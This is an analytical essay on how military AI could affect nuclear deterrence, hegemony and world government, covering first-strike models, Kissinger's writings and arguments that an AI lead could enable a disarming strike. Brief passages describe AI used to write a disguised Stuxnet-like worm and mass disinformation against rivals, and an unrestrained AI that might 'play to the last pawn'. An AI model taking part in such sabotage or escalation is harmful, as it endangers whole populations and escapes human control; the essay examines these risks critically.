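# Military AI and the Great Powers: Strategic Stability, Dominance and World Government

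## Deterrence, the balance of power and world government: the basic ideas

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence to fight, interpret intelligence, advise commanders and develop weapons. The nuclear-armed great powers, chiefly the United States, Russia and China, are adopting it while they renew their nuclear forces. Strategists, AI researchers and political philosophers disagree over whether it will upset relations among these states and, if it does, whether they would remain rivals or come under a single authority.

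The debate often conflates three outcomes. Deterrence among the nuclear powers could become less stable, making a crisis more likely to turn into a war. One state could come to dominate the others. A world government could take the final decision on using force away from every state. Any of these could happen without the other two. Evidence that AI can find hidden missile launchers, for instance, bears directly on stability, less directly on dominance and only remotely on world government.

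### What military AI covers

In intelligence analysis, software sorts satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can, and may pick out a missile truck under a camouflage net. Autonomous weapons are drones, vehicles and vessels that can select and attack a target without a person steering them. In cyber operations, AI searches an opponent's networks for flaws to exploit and its owner's networks for flaws to repair. Decision aids summarise a battle for commanders or propose a response. AI can also do weapons research, such as helping to design a sensor or a missile interceptor, and it might find a new way of detecting submarines.

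Analysts differ most over whether to include AI's use in weapons research. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers only algorithms built for a specific task, which excludes a general-purpose AI that invents new weapons. Forecasts that one state will dominate tend to rely on that possibility.

In late 2026 the strongest AI models, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

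Armed forces have absorbed much less than this. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that the military effects of AI depend more on how organisations build it into training, doctrine and routine than on what any one model can do. Secrecy is heaviest around nuclear command and control, the sensors, command posts, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, report a working assumption that AI there mostly supports maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring and is not used for targeting or launch authority, though outsiders cannot check this.

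### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterring an adversary means persuading it that an act would bring too much harm or too little benefit to be worth trying. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. A first strike against a rival with this capability is suicidal.

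Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used the United States and Russia to show how much protection this gives a weaker state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet when Russia's leaders care enough about an issue, they can raise the risk of nuclear war, and the United States has no leverage left. Deterrence leaves room for pressure, intense competition and even war, but it limits what a stronger state can demand.

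Horowitz defines strategic stability as a condition in which rival nuclear powers feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Under this definition, they may still go to war, but only deliberately, because one of them sees a core interest at stake. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which introduces the collection containing Horowitz's essay, adds the requirement that rivals have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use at any point in a conflict. Suppose a state that is losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. Because that state does not fear a disarming attack, the relationship could still count as stable under Horowitz's definition, but not under the broader one. Horowitz's definition is easier to apply to AI because it ties stability to how safe the weapons themselves are from attack.

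A counterforce strike targets the enemy's nuclear weapons to prevent or limit retaliation. Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the command networks so that no order to retaliate gets through, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliating missiles. A serious attempt would probably combine them, since each could make up for gaps in the others.

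States protect themselves by spreading their nuclear weapons across several kinds of location. The estimates below are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026. Outsiders find such estimates harder to check now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired.

| State | Launchers for long-range land-based missiles | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers | Warheads in military stockpile |
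|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | 13 | 60 | 4,400 |
| China | 475, of which 343 silos and 132 mobile launchers | 6 | 20 | 620 |
| Britain | none | 4 | none | 225 |

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds a missile. Rivals know where the silos are, so the missiles are protected by the concrete and by the number of silos, since an attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each. But silos also give their owner a reason to fire early. Kristensen and Korda point out that a single missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, and that Russia and the United States have long given this danger as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.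 It saves the missiles in the silos but leaves very little time to recognise a false alarm like the one a Soviet warning system raised in 1983.

Mobile launchers are road vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles and move around to avoid being found. Russia and China rely on them, and their crews can hide them under netting or bridges and in tunnels. The United States has none. Winter-Levy said the reason was political, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven past their towns. Bombers sit at known airfields, but they can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, turn back.

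Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is vast and noisy. Britain depends on them entirely. The UK government is committed to keeping at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that each carries about 40 warheads. After a surprise attack, Britain's second strike could therefore depend on one submarine. Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft for a NATO nuclear mission from the early 2030s. Under NATO's sharing arrangement the bombs stay in American custody, so the aircraft would add little to a second strike that Britain could order alone.

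China has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either Russia or the United States, but many of its new silos may still be empty. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, judge that it stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from the missiles. This makes an unauthorised launch very difficult, but it presumably also gives an attacker who achieved complete surprise fixed storage sites to target, wherever the truck-mounted launchers were.

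### When a first strike would pay

A short formula captures the logic. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives it as a point of comparison for the race to build human-level AI, and credits the political scientist Robert Powell's models of nuclear brinkmanship. Suppose that a first strike costs I to carry out and has a probability p of destroying the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate. Success brings a prize worth V. Failure brings retaliation and damage D. The strike is then worth, on average, pV − (1 − p)D − I. Tan sets the value of waiting at zero, since a state that waits survives and keeps what it has. Striking therefore pays only if

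V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose the cost of the operation, I, is 10 and the damage from retaliation, D, is 1,000, in the same unit. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must exceed 1,020, which is more than the damage from retaliation. The threshold falls to about 122 at p = 0.9 and about 20 at p = 0.99. If success were certain, the prize would only have to exceed the cost of the operation, 10. In this model, deterrence holds up well against an attacker with a good chance of success, but weakens quickly over the last few percentage points before certainty.

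AI affects the threshold mainly by changing p. Cheaper drones and missiles might lower I, but halving I at p = 0.9 lowers the threshold only from 122 to 117. Missile defences that halved D would lower it to 67, but raising p to 0.99 would lower it further. AI can raise or lower p, because defenders can also use it to run decoys, guard networks and watch for intruders.

High values of p are hard to reach because one surviving weapon may be enough for retaliation. If an attacker could destroy each of China's 132 long-range mobile launchers with 99 percent reliability, and each attempt were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 27 percent, which would put the threshold near 2,800. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a failure rate of only about one in 13,000 per launcher. Real attempts would not be independent, because one good tracking method could expose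 every launcher and a flaw in that method could spare many of them. The calculation therefore shows the scale of the task but does not predict the result of an attack.

Leaders act on the p they believe in, which may be wrong. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Would he accept it, or would he wonder whether the system was foolproof? Suppose that in the formula the true p is 0.9, the president believes it is 0.99, and the prize is worth 50. The president would calculate an expected gain of about 30 from a strike that actually has an expected loss of 65. Exercises could not settle which p was right, because no state has ever tried to disarm a large nuclear power.

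Waiting may be worth less than the zero assumed so far, because a leader may fear that the rival is about to strike. If the leader puts the probability of that at q, and the damage would again be D, waiting is worth −qD and the threshold falls to (I + (1 − p)D − qD) / p. With p and q both at 0.5, the threshold is 20, about the same as for a nearly perfect strike by an attacker who has no fear of being struck first. Two states could therefore be under heavy pressure to strike first even though neither had much hope of disarming the other. Rumours about a rival's AI might be enough to raise q, whether or not the AI worked.

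### Anarchy, hegemony and world government

No authority stands above the nuclear powers or any other state. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though it doesn't imply disorder, since states still trade, sign treaties and keep most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists, and especially today's neorealists, see this absence of government as the main determinant of international political outcomes. A state that fears attack has no higher authority to protect it, so it arms itself or looks for allies.

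A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can impose its will on all the others. Before 1945 it depended largely on armies, fleets, industry and alliances. Nuclear weapons allowed a weak state to resist a much stronger one. Russia has about twenty times as many warheads as Britain, but it could not conquer Britain without suffering unbearable damage as long as the British submarine on patrol stayed hidden. The balance among nuclear powers therefore depends heavily on whether each state's second-strike forces would survive an attack. If AI greatly raised p for only one state, it could upset the balance without any change in the number of warheads.

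Hegemony is the dominance of one state over others that keep their own governments. The United States' dealings with France and Arkansas show how this differs from world government. The United States was by far the strongest member of NATO when, in 1966, President Charles de Gaulle took France out of the alliance's integrated military command and told American troops to leave. The United States objected but withdrew them. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas had used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in the army. The federal government had a great deal of influence over France, but it had the final say on the use of force in Arkansas, as a world government would in every country.

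The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as all humankind united under one political authority. For war and peace, the essential feature is a single authority with the final say over the use of force everywhere, whether it arises by conquest or by agreement. Such an authority need not abolish states or take over domestic matters such as schools. Dante, writing in the early fourteenth century, wanted one emperor to rule over kings who would keep their kingdoms. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed, for Europe alone, that princes transfer their right to make war to a common congress and fight together against any prince who defied it.

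Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher most closely associated with the view that people need a ruler to stop them from fighting each other, did not extend that argument to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that states protect their subjects' work and livelihoods, so a world of many sovereigns is far less miserable than life without any government, and the case for a ruler above them is weaker. Immanuel Kant worried that a single power ruling over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse.

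Dominance and world government also differ in how much the strongest state must do to achieve them. A state that used AI to disarm its rivals could become a hegemon within days. To become a world government, it would have to stop them from rearming, year after year, with inspectors, courts and probably garrisons in countries of more than a hundred million people. States that agreed to a common authority would have to do the same inspection and enforcement, but they could share the work, and none would have to win a war first.

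## Kissinger's view: AI makes the balance of power hard to know

A balance of power restrains states only if their leaders can tell, at least roughly, how strong the other side is. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union while serving Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, came to believe that AI would prevent leaders from knowing this. He developed the argument between 2018 and his death in November 2023.

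Kissinger wrote most of his work on AI with other people. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-wrote both of Kissinger's books on the subject. Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, joined them for the second, *Genesis* (2024). It came out a year after Kissinger died, as did an extract from it in the journal Foreign Affairs, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before his death, but the views in the book and the extract belong to all three authors.

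### From the game of Go to arms control

Kissinger's first essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), had little to do with great powers. He wrote it after hearing a conference talk about a program that taught itself to play Go. He worried that such programs could find good answers without giving reasons for them. He thought people might come to depend on judgments they could not follow, while governments looked mainly at AI's uses in security and intelligence.

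Kissinger turned to strategy a year later in *The Metamorphosis* (2019), which he wrote for the same magazine with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Arms control requires each side to declare what it has and let the other side check. But a state whose AI has devised a new weapon or tactic benefits from its rival's ignorance, and would lose that benefit by disclosing the invention in negotiations. *The Metamorphosis* asks whether weapons of unknowable power would make war more or less likely, and whether fear would tempt states to strike first, but leaves both questions open.

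Their book *The Age of AI* followed in 2021. Newsweek printed the part on war as *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher. They ask in the book at what point superiority stops affecting the outcome of a conflict, a question Gardels treats as central in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. Troops, ships and silos can be located and counted, but a computer network in ordinary civilian use can also launch an attack that nobody can trace.

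Kissinger put the contrast more plainly that December in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), saying that nuclear technology was large and "could be counted". He added that officials who warn an adversary about a danger may teach the adversary something it has not yet developed.

### Why states cannot count AI as they counted missiles

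*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, gives the fullest account of what counting weapons made possible. Kissinger and Allison recall that Washington and Moscow accepted limits even while they raced each other, because each side could verify what the other was doing. The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, restricted missile defences in 1972 and eventually reduced their launchers.

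The years before spy satellites support Kissinger's concern about a balance of power that is hard to know. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

AI is much easier to hide. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt point out that companies already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet. They expect some developers to move into bunkers with their own nuclear reactors, to stop publishing, or even to publish false research. They cite as a precedent the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped writing about atomic fission and concluded that the United States was building a bomb. The story also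 counts against them, because Flyorov correctly inferred from the silence that the project existed, though he could not have learned from it how far the Americans had got.

Even perfect spying would not reveal the balance of power, because there is no single total to compare. AI is part of many technologies, and a country that leads in one may not lead in another. For example, a country with the best software for breaking into networks could have mediocre drones. The largest model does not always win, either. The extract compares small, specialised systems to a swarm of drones that cannot sink an aircraft carrier but can put it out of action.

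Estimates also go out of date. Missile silos take years to build, and analysts can watch the construction. But in AI, the three authors argue, one theoretical breakthrough could put a state ahead of a rival that had seemed to lead by a year or more.

Leaders who cannot trust their estimates of the balance of power will plan for the worst. They will put speed and secrecy before safety, and may deploy AI before it is ready, hoping to deter interference. A rival sees only the haste and secrecy, and has to infer the motive from them.

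In the formula for a first strike, a leader who fears attack needs a smaller prize to justify striking, even if the rival has done nothing new. But ignorance can also restrain a leader. Suppose a president believes that a strike has a 90 percent chance of success. With the same costs as before, the smallest prize that would justify it is about 122. Advisers then warn that the rival may have a hidden AI defence that would cut the chance of success to 30 percent, and the president thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it exists. The average chance of success falls to 60 percent, and the smallest prize that would justify a strike rises to about 683. Kissinger's argument must therefore also assume that not knowing makes leaders more afraid of being attacked than doubtful about attacking. In 2019 he and his co-authors treated this as an open question. The 2024 extract assumes that the fear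 is stronger, but offers no new evidence for this.

Kissinger and Allison's own account of the Cuban missile crisis raises another doubt. In 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. President Kennedy could be deterred without an accurate measure of the balance, as long as he knew that enough Soviet weapons would survive. If this is generally true, uncertainty about a rival's AI threatens nuclear deterrence only when it casts doubt on whether a state could still retaliate after a first strike, for instance if the rival might secretly have learned to find submarines or cut command networks. Kissinger's argument is stronger for conflicts below the nuclear level, such as a cyber campaign or a naval clash, where relative strength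 matters more.

Some inputs to AI can be counted, though. The historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution, lists advanced chip factories, lithography machines and electricity among the constraints on the AI race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that tighter export controls would give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

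Such figures indicate a country's capacity, but not what its models can do. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Counting Anthropic's chips would not have revealed that Mythos could do this. Outsiders know because Anthropic announced it, and a military laboratory might not have announced a similar finding.

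### The first owner of superintelligence

The extract's most extreme case is superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt suggest that anyone who possessed it might first want to make sure that nobody else did, and would expect rivals to be planning the same. The owner could act on this without starting a war. It could use AI to write a better-disguised version of Stuxnet, the computer worm thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and leave the rival's scientists searching for faults. It could also flood the rival's media with disinformation frightening enough to turn the public there against AI. Schmidt later co-wrote the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, which treats the threat of sabotage as a way for rivals to hold each other back.

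This claim fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If nobody can measure AI capability reliably, the first owner of superintelligence may not know that it is first, and its rivals may not know when they have run out of time. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* makes a related complaint, that *Genesis* refers to the weeks and days before the first superintelligence arrives as if the arrival would have an identifiable date. The danger may not require a clear threshold, though, because a government that merely believes its rival is close has a reason to act. Under Kissinger's assumptions, that belief would often be wrong.

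Speaking for himself in 2021, Kissinger put less value on being ahead. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a technological lead is not decisive in itself if a country cannot explain what the lead is for. He held to the old principle that no state or group of states should achieve hegemony, but he admitted that AI was changing both what hegemony meant and how to resist it.

### Four futures and a licensing body

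The extract describes four possible outcomes. If states keep control of AI, they could end up in a "hegemonic stasis", which presumably means one dominant power that nobody can dislodge, or in a new equilibrium of AI-equipped states. If they lose control, power could pass to the companies that own AI. These might form alliances and take over the work of governments, competing for users' loyalty where states had competed for land. Or freely copied models could spread power among small groups, perhaps religious ones, each able to provide for and defend itself within limits.

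These futures come without probabilities or an explanation of what would lead to one rather than another, so nobody can test them as forecasts. Recent events bear on the last two. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison thought private AI developers were far ahead of anything in government, and Ferguson describes about five American companies racing almost without regulation. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 only asks some of them to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

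Yet the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude, alongside a Palantir targeting system, in its 2026 war with Iran. Here the state seems to be using companies, which are far from replacing it. The claim that AI will scatter power has somewhat better support. Anthropic expected open-source models and foreign programmes to match the Mythos model within 6 to 18 months, though a small group would lack the computing power to use such a model on a large scale.

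World government is not among the four futures, but *Genesis* proposes a narrower global authority. In *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, Mitchell Reiss (2025), a former American diplomat, describes it as a supranational body that could license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate operations. It would govern AI and leave armies to states. Reiss asks how it would ensure compliance and punish violators. If a nuclear power refused to close an unlicensed facility, the body would have to give way, rely on other states to act, or have forces of its own. Only the last option would bring it close to a world government.

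In a passage that Losey quotes, Kissinger and his co-authors expect something closer to a balance of power, with "not just one supreme AI" but several in different parts of the world. These systems could act as counterweights to one another and might keep the peace better than people have. They also hope that AI could help govern at a global scale by finding solutions that reconcile competing interests, and that states might accept it as an impartial mediator.

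The same extract gives a good reason to doubt this. Awareness of their own weaknesses has often restrained human leaders, and the extract raises the question of what would restrain an AI that has no such awareness and feels no pain. It adds that a chess program that had never learned when the game ends might play to the last pawn. Even if AIs did prove restrained, a government would still have to judge whether its rival's AI was an honest mediator or a weapon, and Kissinger thought it would lack that kind of knowledge.

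### The comparison with 1914

Kissinger often returned to the outbreak of the First World War. In *How to avoid another world war* (The Spectator, 2022), he wrote that Europe's leaders sleepwalked into a conflict that none of them would have entered if they had foreseen how it would end. Their alliances and mobilisation schedules turned one murder in Sarajevo into a general war, and they did not understand how much technology had strengthened their armies. He saw the same danger in computers that set strategy faster than leaders can control it.

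The following May he applied the comparison to the United States and China, calling their position a "classic pre-World War I situation", as Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. He said neither side had much room for political concessions, so any disturbance could have catastrophic consequences. He also thought that mutual assured destruction and AI made the situation different from earlier ones in which similar powers had gone to war.

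The comparison supports only part of his argument. The general staffs of 1914 could count one another's divisions fairly well, and German generals feared Russia because they could see its army and railways growing. But they misjudged the kind of war those armies would fight. So 1914 is evidence that leaders can misunderstand the effect of new weapons and that rigid schedules can hurry them, but it is weak evidence that wars happen because rivals cannot count each other's weapons. Nuclear weapons also weaken the parallel, because no leader today could expect a war between great powers to cause little destruction.

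### What Kissinger and Allison proposed

By November 2022 Kissinger was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Ignatius quotes him as saying there would be "a mad race for some catastrophe" if the leading powers found no way to limit AI.

In their article a year later, Kissinger and Allison first reject a six-month pause in AI development, a ban on AI and control by a global governmental body, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They argue that no great power has ever given up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority if every other country agreed not to build any, but the Soviet Union refused.

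They propose starting with a national commission in Washington, which would draw up mandatory safeguards, such as testing new models for extreme risks before release and tracking the computing power needed to train them. The American and Chinese presidents would meet privately to discuss how each saw the dangers and what each was doing about them, advised by a group of scientists from both countries. The states with advanced AI would then hold formal negotiations, leading to an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

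Kissinger and Allison's account of AI undermines their proposals for controlling it. They say that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where states could verify them, and that the deployment of AI is difficult to observe. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check seals, but their article does not say what AI inspectors would examine. It also warns that AI is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations, then recommends commissions, summits and talks that would take years. According to Coleman, in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, Kissinger hoped for rules like those of the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie, his co-authors on *Genesis*, cautioned that the pace of innovation would make such rules hard to implement.

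Other reviewers of *Genesis* were also more impressed by its warnings than by its answers. The book left Reiss with deep foreboding, but he doubted that other states would accept a permanently subordinate position under a joint American and Chinese arrangement. He thought the diplomacy so far, including a 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, fell "miles short" of what was needed. Bayesian Investor thought the book was mostly right that AI matters a great deal, but "frustratingly abstract and vague" about why. *Publishers Weekly* was harsher, calling the book "warmed-over".

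The more modest measures in *The Age of AI* hold up better because most of them do not require either side to know how good the other's AI is. Gardels lists regular talks between the leaders of rival states, a comparison of military doctrines, checks that cyberattacks cannot disable nuclear command and control or early warning, and ways to give leaders more time in a crisis. Protecting its own warning systems, for example, makes a government safer whatever its rival has built.

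### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson admires Kissinger and wrote the foreword to *Genesis*, so his paper continues Kissinger's argument and is not an independent check on it. It opens with Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Ferguson concedes that its many critics considered it flawed, but he thinks it identified the central problem of its time, which was that a threat of all-out nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out could mean Armageddon. Kissinger's answer was limited nuclear war. Academic strategists never accepted the idea, though NATO built it into its plans for defending Europe.

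Ferguson believes that the United States and China are now in a race like the one that led to the Cuban missile crisis. Because America is ahead, Chinese leaders may fear a crippling cyberattack and decide to act first. He thinks they might do so by asserting the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, as a step towards controlling the island's advanced chip factories.

His best illustration of Kissinger's mechanism is the war with Iran. He says press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's role in the American strikes, but almost certainly still frightened America's adversaries. The evidence that China's leaders are close to acting on such fears is much weaker. He cites an article in which Chen Yixin, China's head of state security, called for research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets, but a cautious official in any country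 might write the same.

Ferguson proposes détente, the easing of tensions that Kissinger pursued with the Soviet Union. The Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* explains that Kissinger saw détente as a middle way between the drift to war in 1914 and the appeasement of the 1930s, and that it did not require friendship. Ferguson wants an arms control agreement that extends to AI, under which the two countries would use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

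Ferguson expects China to be willing to talk now because he thinks that being behind makes it vulnerable to American pre-emption. In the Cold War, however, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic forces until it had caught up, and in 1946, when it was also weak, it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. A state that is behind may fear that an agreement would keep it there, and inspections would show its rival how far behind it was.

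The United States has its own reasons to refuse. Ferguson answers that the country is weaker than it looks. It ran down its munitions in Iran, could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force without unacceptable losses, and has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. These are good reasons to avoid an arms race, but a government short of money and munitions might also conclude that its AI lead is the one advantage it should not bargain away.

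## The case that an AI lead could let one state dominate

Whether a government should bargain away a lead in AI depends on what it could do with that lead. On the most ambitious view, a state far enough ahead could build weapons so cheaply that it could achieve nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering serious retaliation. Primacy would let the state coerce its rivals and eventually dominate them, which might lead to a single authority over the whole world.

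In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) argues that a lead in AI could let one state coerce others, but he takes the case no further. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to do most programming and much engineering design by the mid-2030s. He thinks this could be enough for coercion, even without superintelligence, if one state were well ahead.

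### Six requirements for a disarming strike

According to Pimpale, an attacker must do six things at once:

1. Prevent launch on warning, with weapons that arrive too fast for the rival to react or by disrupting its warning systems.
2. Track the rival's missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
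5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale's central claim is that cost, rather than physics, has kept these capabilities out of reach. In the 1980s, for example, the United States studied Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to station thousands of small interceptors in orbit, but later abandoned it as too expensive. It has returned to the idea with its Golden Dome programme. Pimpale thinks AI could make tens of thousands of such interceptors affordable, along with radar satellites and underwater drones that might find submarines.

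Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little fallout. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and he thinks states are willing to start wars with that many deaths. This partly answers the humanitarian objection, but a leader might still refuse to be the first since 1945 to use a nuclear weapon in war, however small.

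Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that the attack would be easiest in peacetime and without warning. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, bombers at their airfields and most submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, and hit everything else before the rival's leaders could give an order. In a crisis, the rival would disperse its forces, making the attack much harder.

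Surprise is hard to reconcile with the fifth requirement. Pimpale admits that nobody could hide a huge field of interceptors, and a rival that saw one being built would probably keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road. Allies also complicate the plan, because China would have to consider the British and French arsenals if it attacked the United States.

### What AI could do to the price of weapons

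Pimpale's economic argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. Suppose a lagging state can build another nuclear missile for $1 million, and the leading state needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The leading state must spend ten dollars for each dollar its rival spends, which makes missile defence uneconomical. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the leading state spends only ten cents for each dollar its rival spends, and the rival can no longer protect its deterrent just by building more missiles.

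The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. According to Pimpale, each of America's current long-range interceptors has about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If the shots were independent, stopping one warhead with 99 percent confidence would take six interceptors. At $100,000 each, those would cost $600,000, still less than the missile. But stopping a missile with four warheads would take $2.4 million worth of interceptors, which would return the cost advantage to the lagging state.

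On the other hand, the interceptors would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to build 20 missiles, for $20 million, to have one survive. A $10 million interceptor would cost half as much, though the leading state would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other 19. The case for primacy is strongest here, because a good first strike and a moderately good defence could together achieve what neither could alone.

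The argument still depends on AI making weapons much cheaper, perhaps by a factor of ten. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American satellite-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that it could. Research and development makes up 28 percent of spending at one and 48 percent at the other. Sales, legal work, finance and other administration make up another 21 to 22 percent. He regards most of the work in these categories as mental labour that AI could do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the cost of the products and services sold, which covers materials and welding as well as engineering and quality checks.

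The shares are accurate. Firefly's match the 2025 results in Firefly Aerospace's *Form 8-K* (2026), and Rocket Lab's match the 2024 figures on edgar.tools, a website that compiles company filings. But the shares are too small to produce a tenfold saving, which requires costs to fall by 90 percent. If AI did all the research, development and administration at no cost, Rocket Lab's costs would fall by about half and Firefly's by about 69 percent.

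Some of that spending also goes on things other than mental labour. Firefly Aerospace had operating expenses of $291 million in 2025, which include research, development and administration but not the cost of sales. According to a note to its accounts, about $122 million of this went on pay and $77 million on materials and consumables. Eliminating all that pay would reduce the company's total costs by only 29 percent, though the saving could be larger because the cost of sales also includes some engineers' pay.

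Pimpale answers that the parts a company buys are also expensive mainly because of mental labour. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, but its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a good reason to expect AI to make satellites cheaper. But ordering thousands of star trackers would lower the cost of each one even without AI, and a state that lags in AI could place such an order too.

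Firefly is also an odd model for a weapons factory, since it spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned in revenue. In a factory making tens of thousands of interceptors, design would be a much smaller share of the cost of each one, and materials and assembly a larger share.

Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but the cost of silos might limit the savings. Each interceptor now sits in its own silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual work, and he does not expect AI to make silos much cheaper. An interceptor with its silo would therefore cost $24 million instead of $91 million. The cost would fall further if several interceptors shared a silo, as he suggests they could. He also thinks that a company like SpaceX could probably build the interceptor for a quarter of today's price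 without AI.

He acknowledges that mass production is the largest technical uncertainty. AI may design a good interceptor quickly, but building hundreds of thousands of them depends on know-how that workers and managers often acquire only by doing the job.

### From a fast jump to a lead nobody can answer

Cheap weapons would not give one state primacy if its rivals soon had them too. Many who expect dominance therefore base their case on an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider this possible but not certain, and explain that it could involve hardware as well as software. AI would find better ways to train its successors, design better chips and help factories make more of them. Each successor would do the same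 work faster, and its owner could run many copies of it.

The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months matters. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Suppose China's AI follows the same path as America's, seven months behind, and that one number can measure capability. If capability doubles every year, America's AI is about 1.5 times as capable as China's. If an intelligence explosion shortens the doubling time to one month, it is 128 times as capable. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly finds it plausible that in a rapid explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents.

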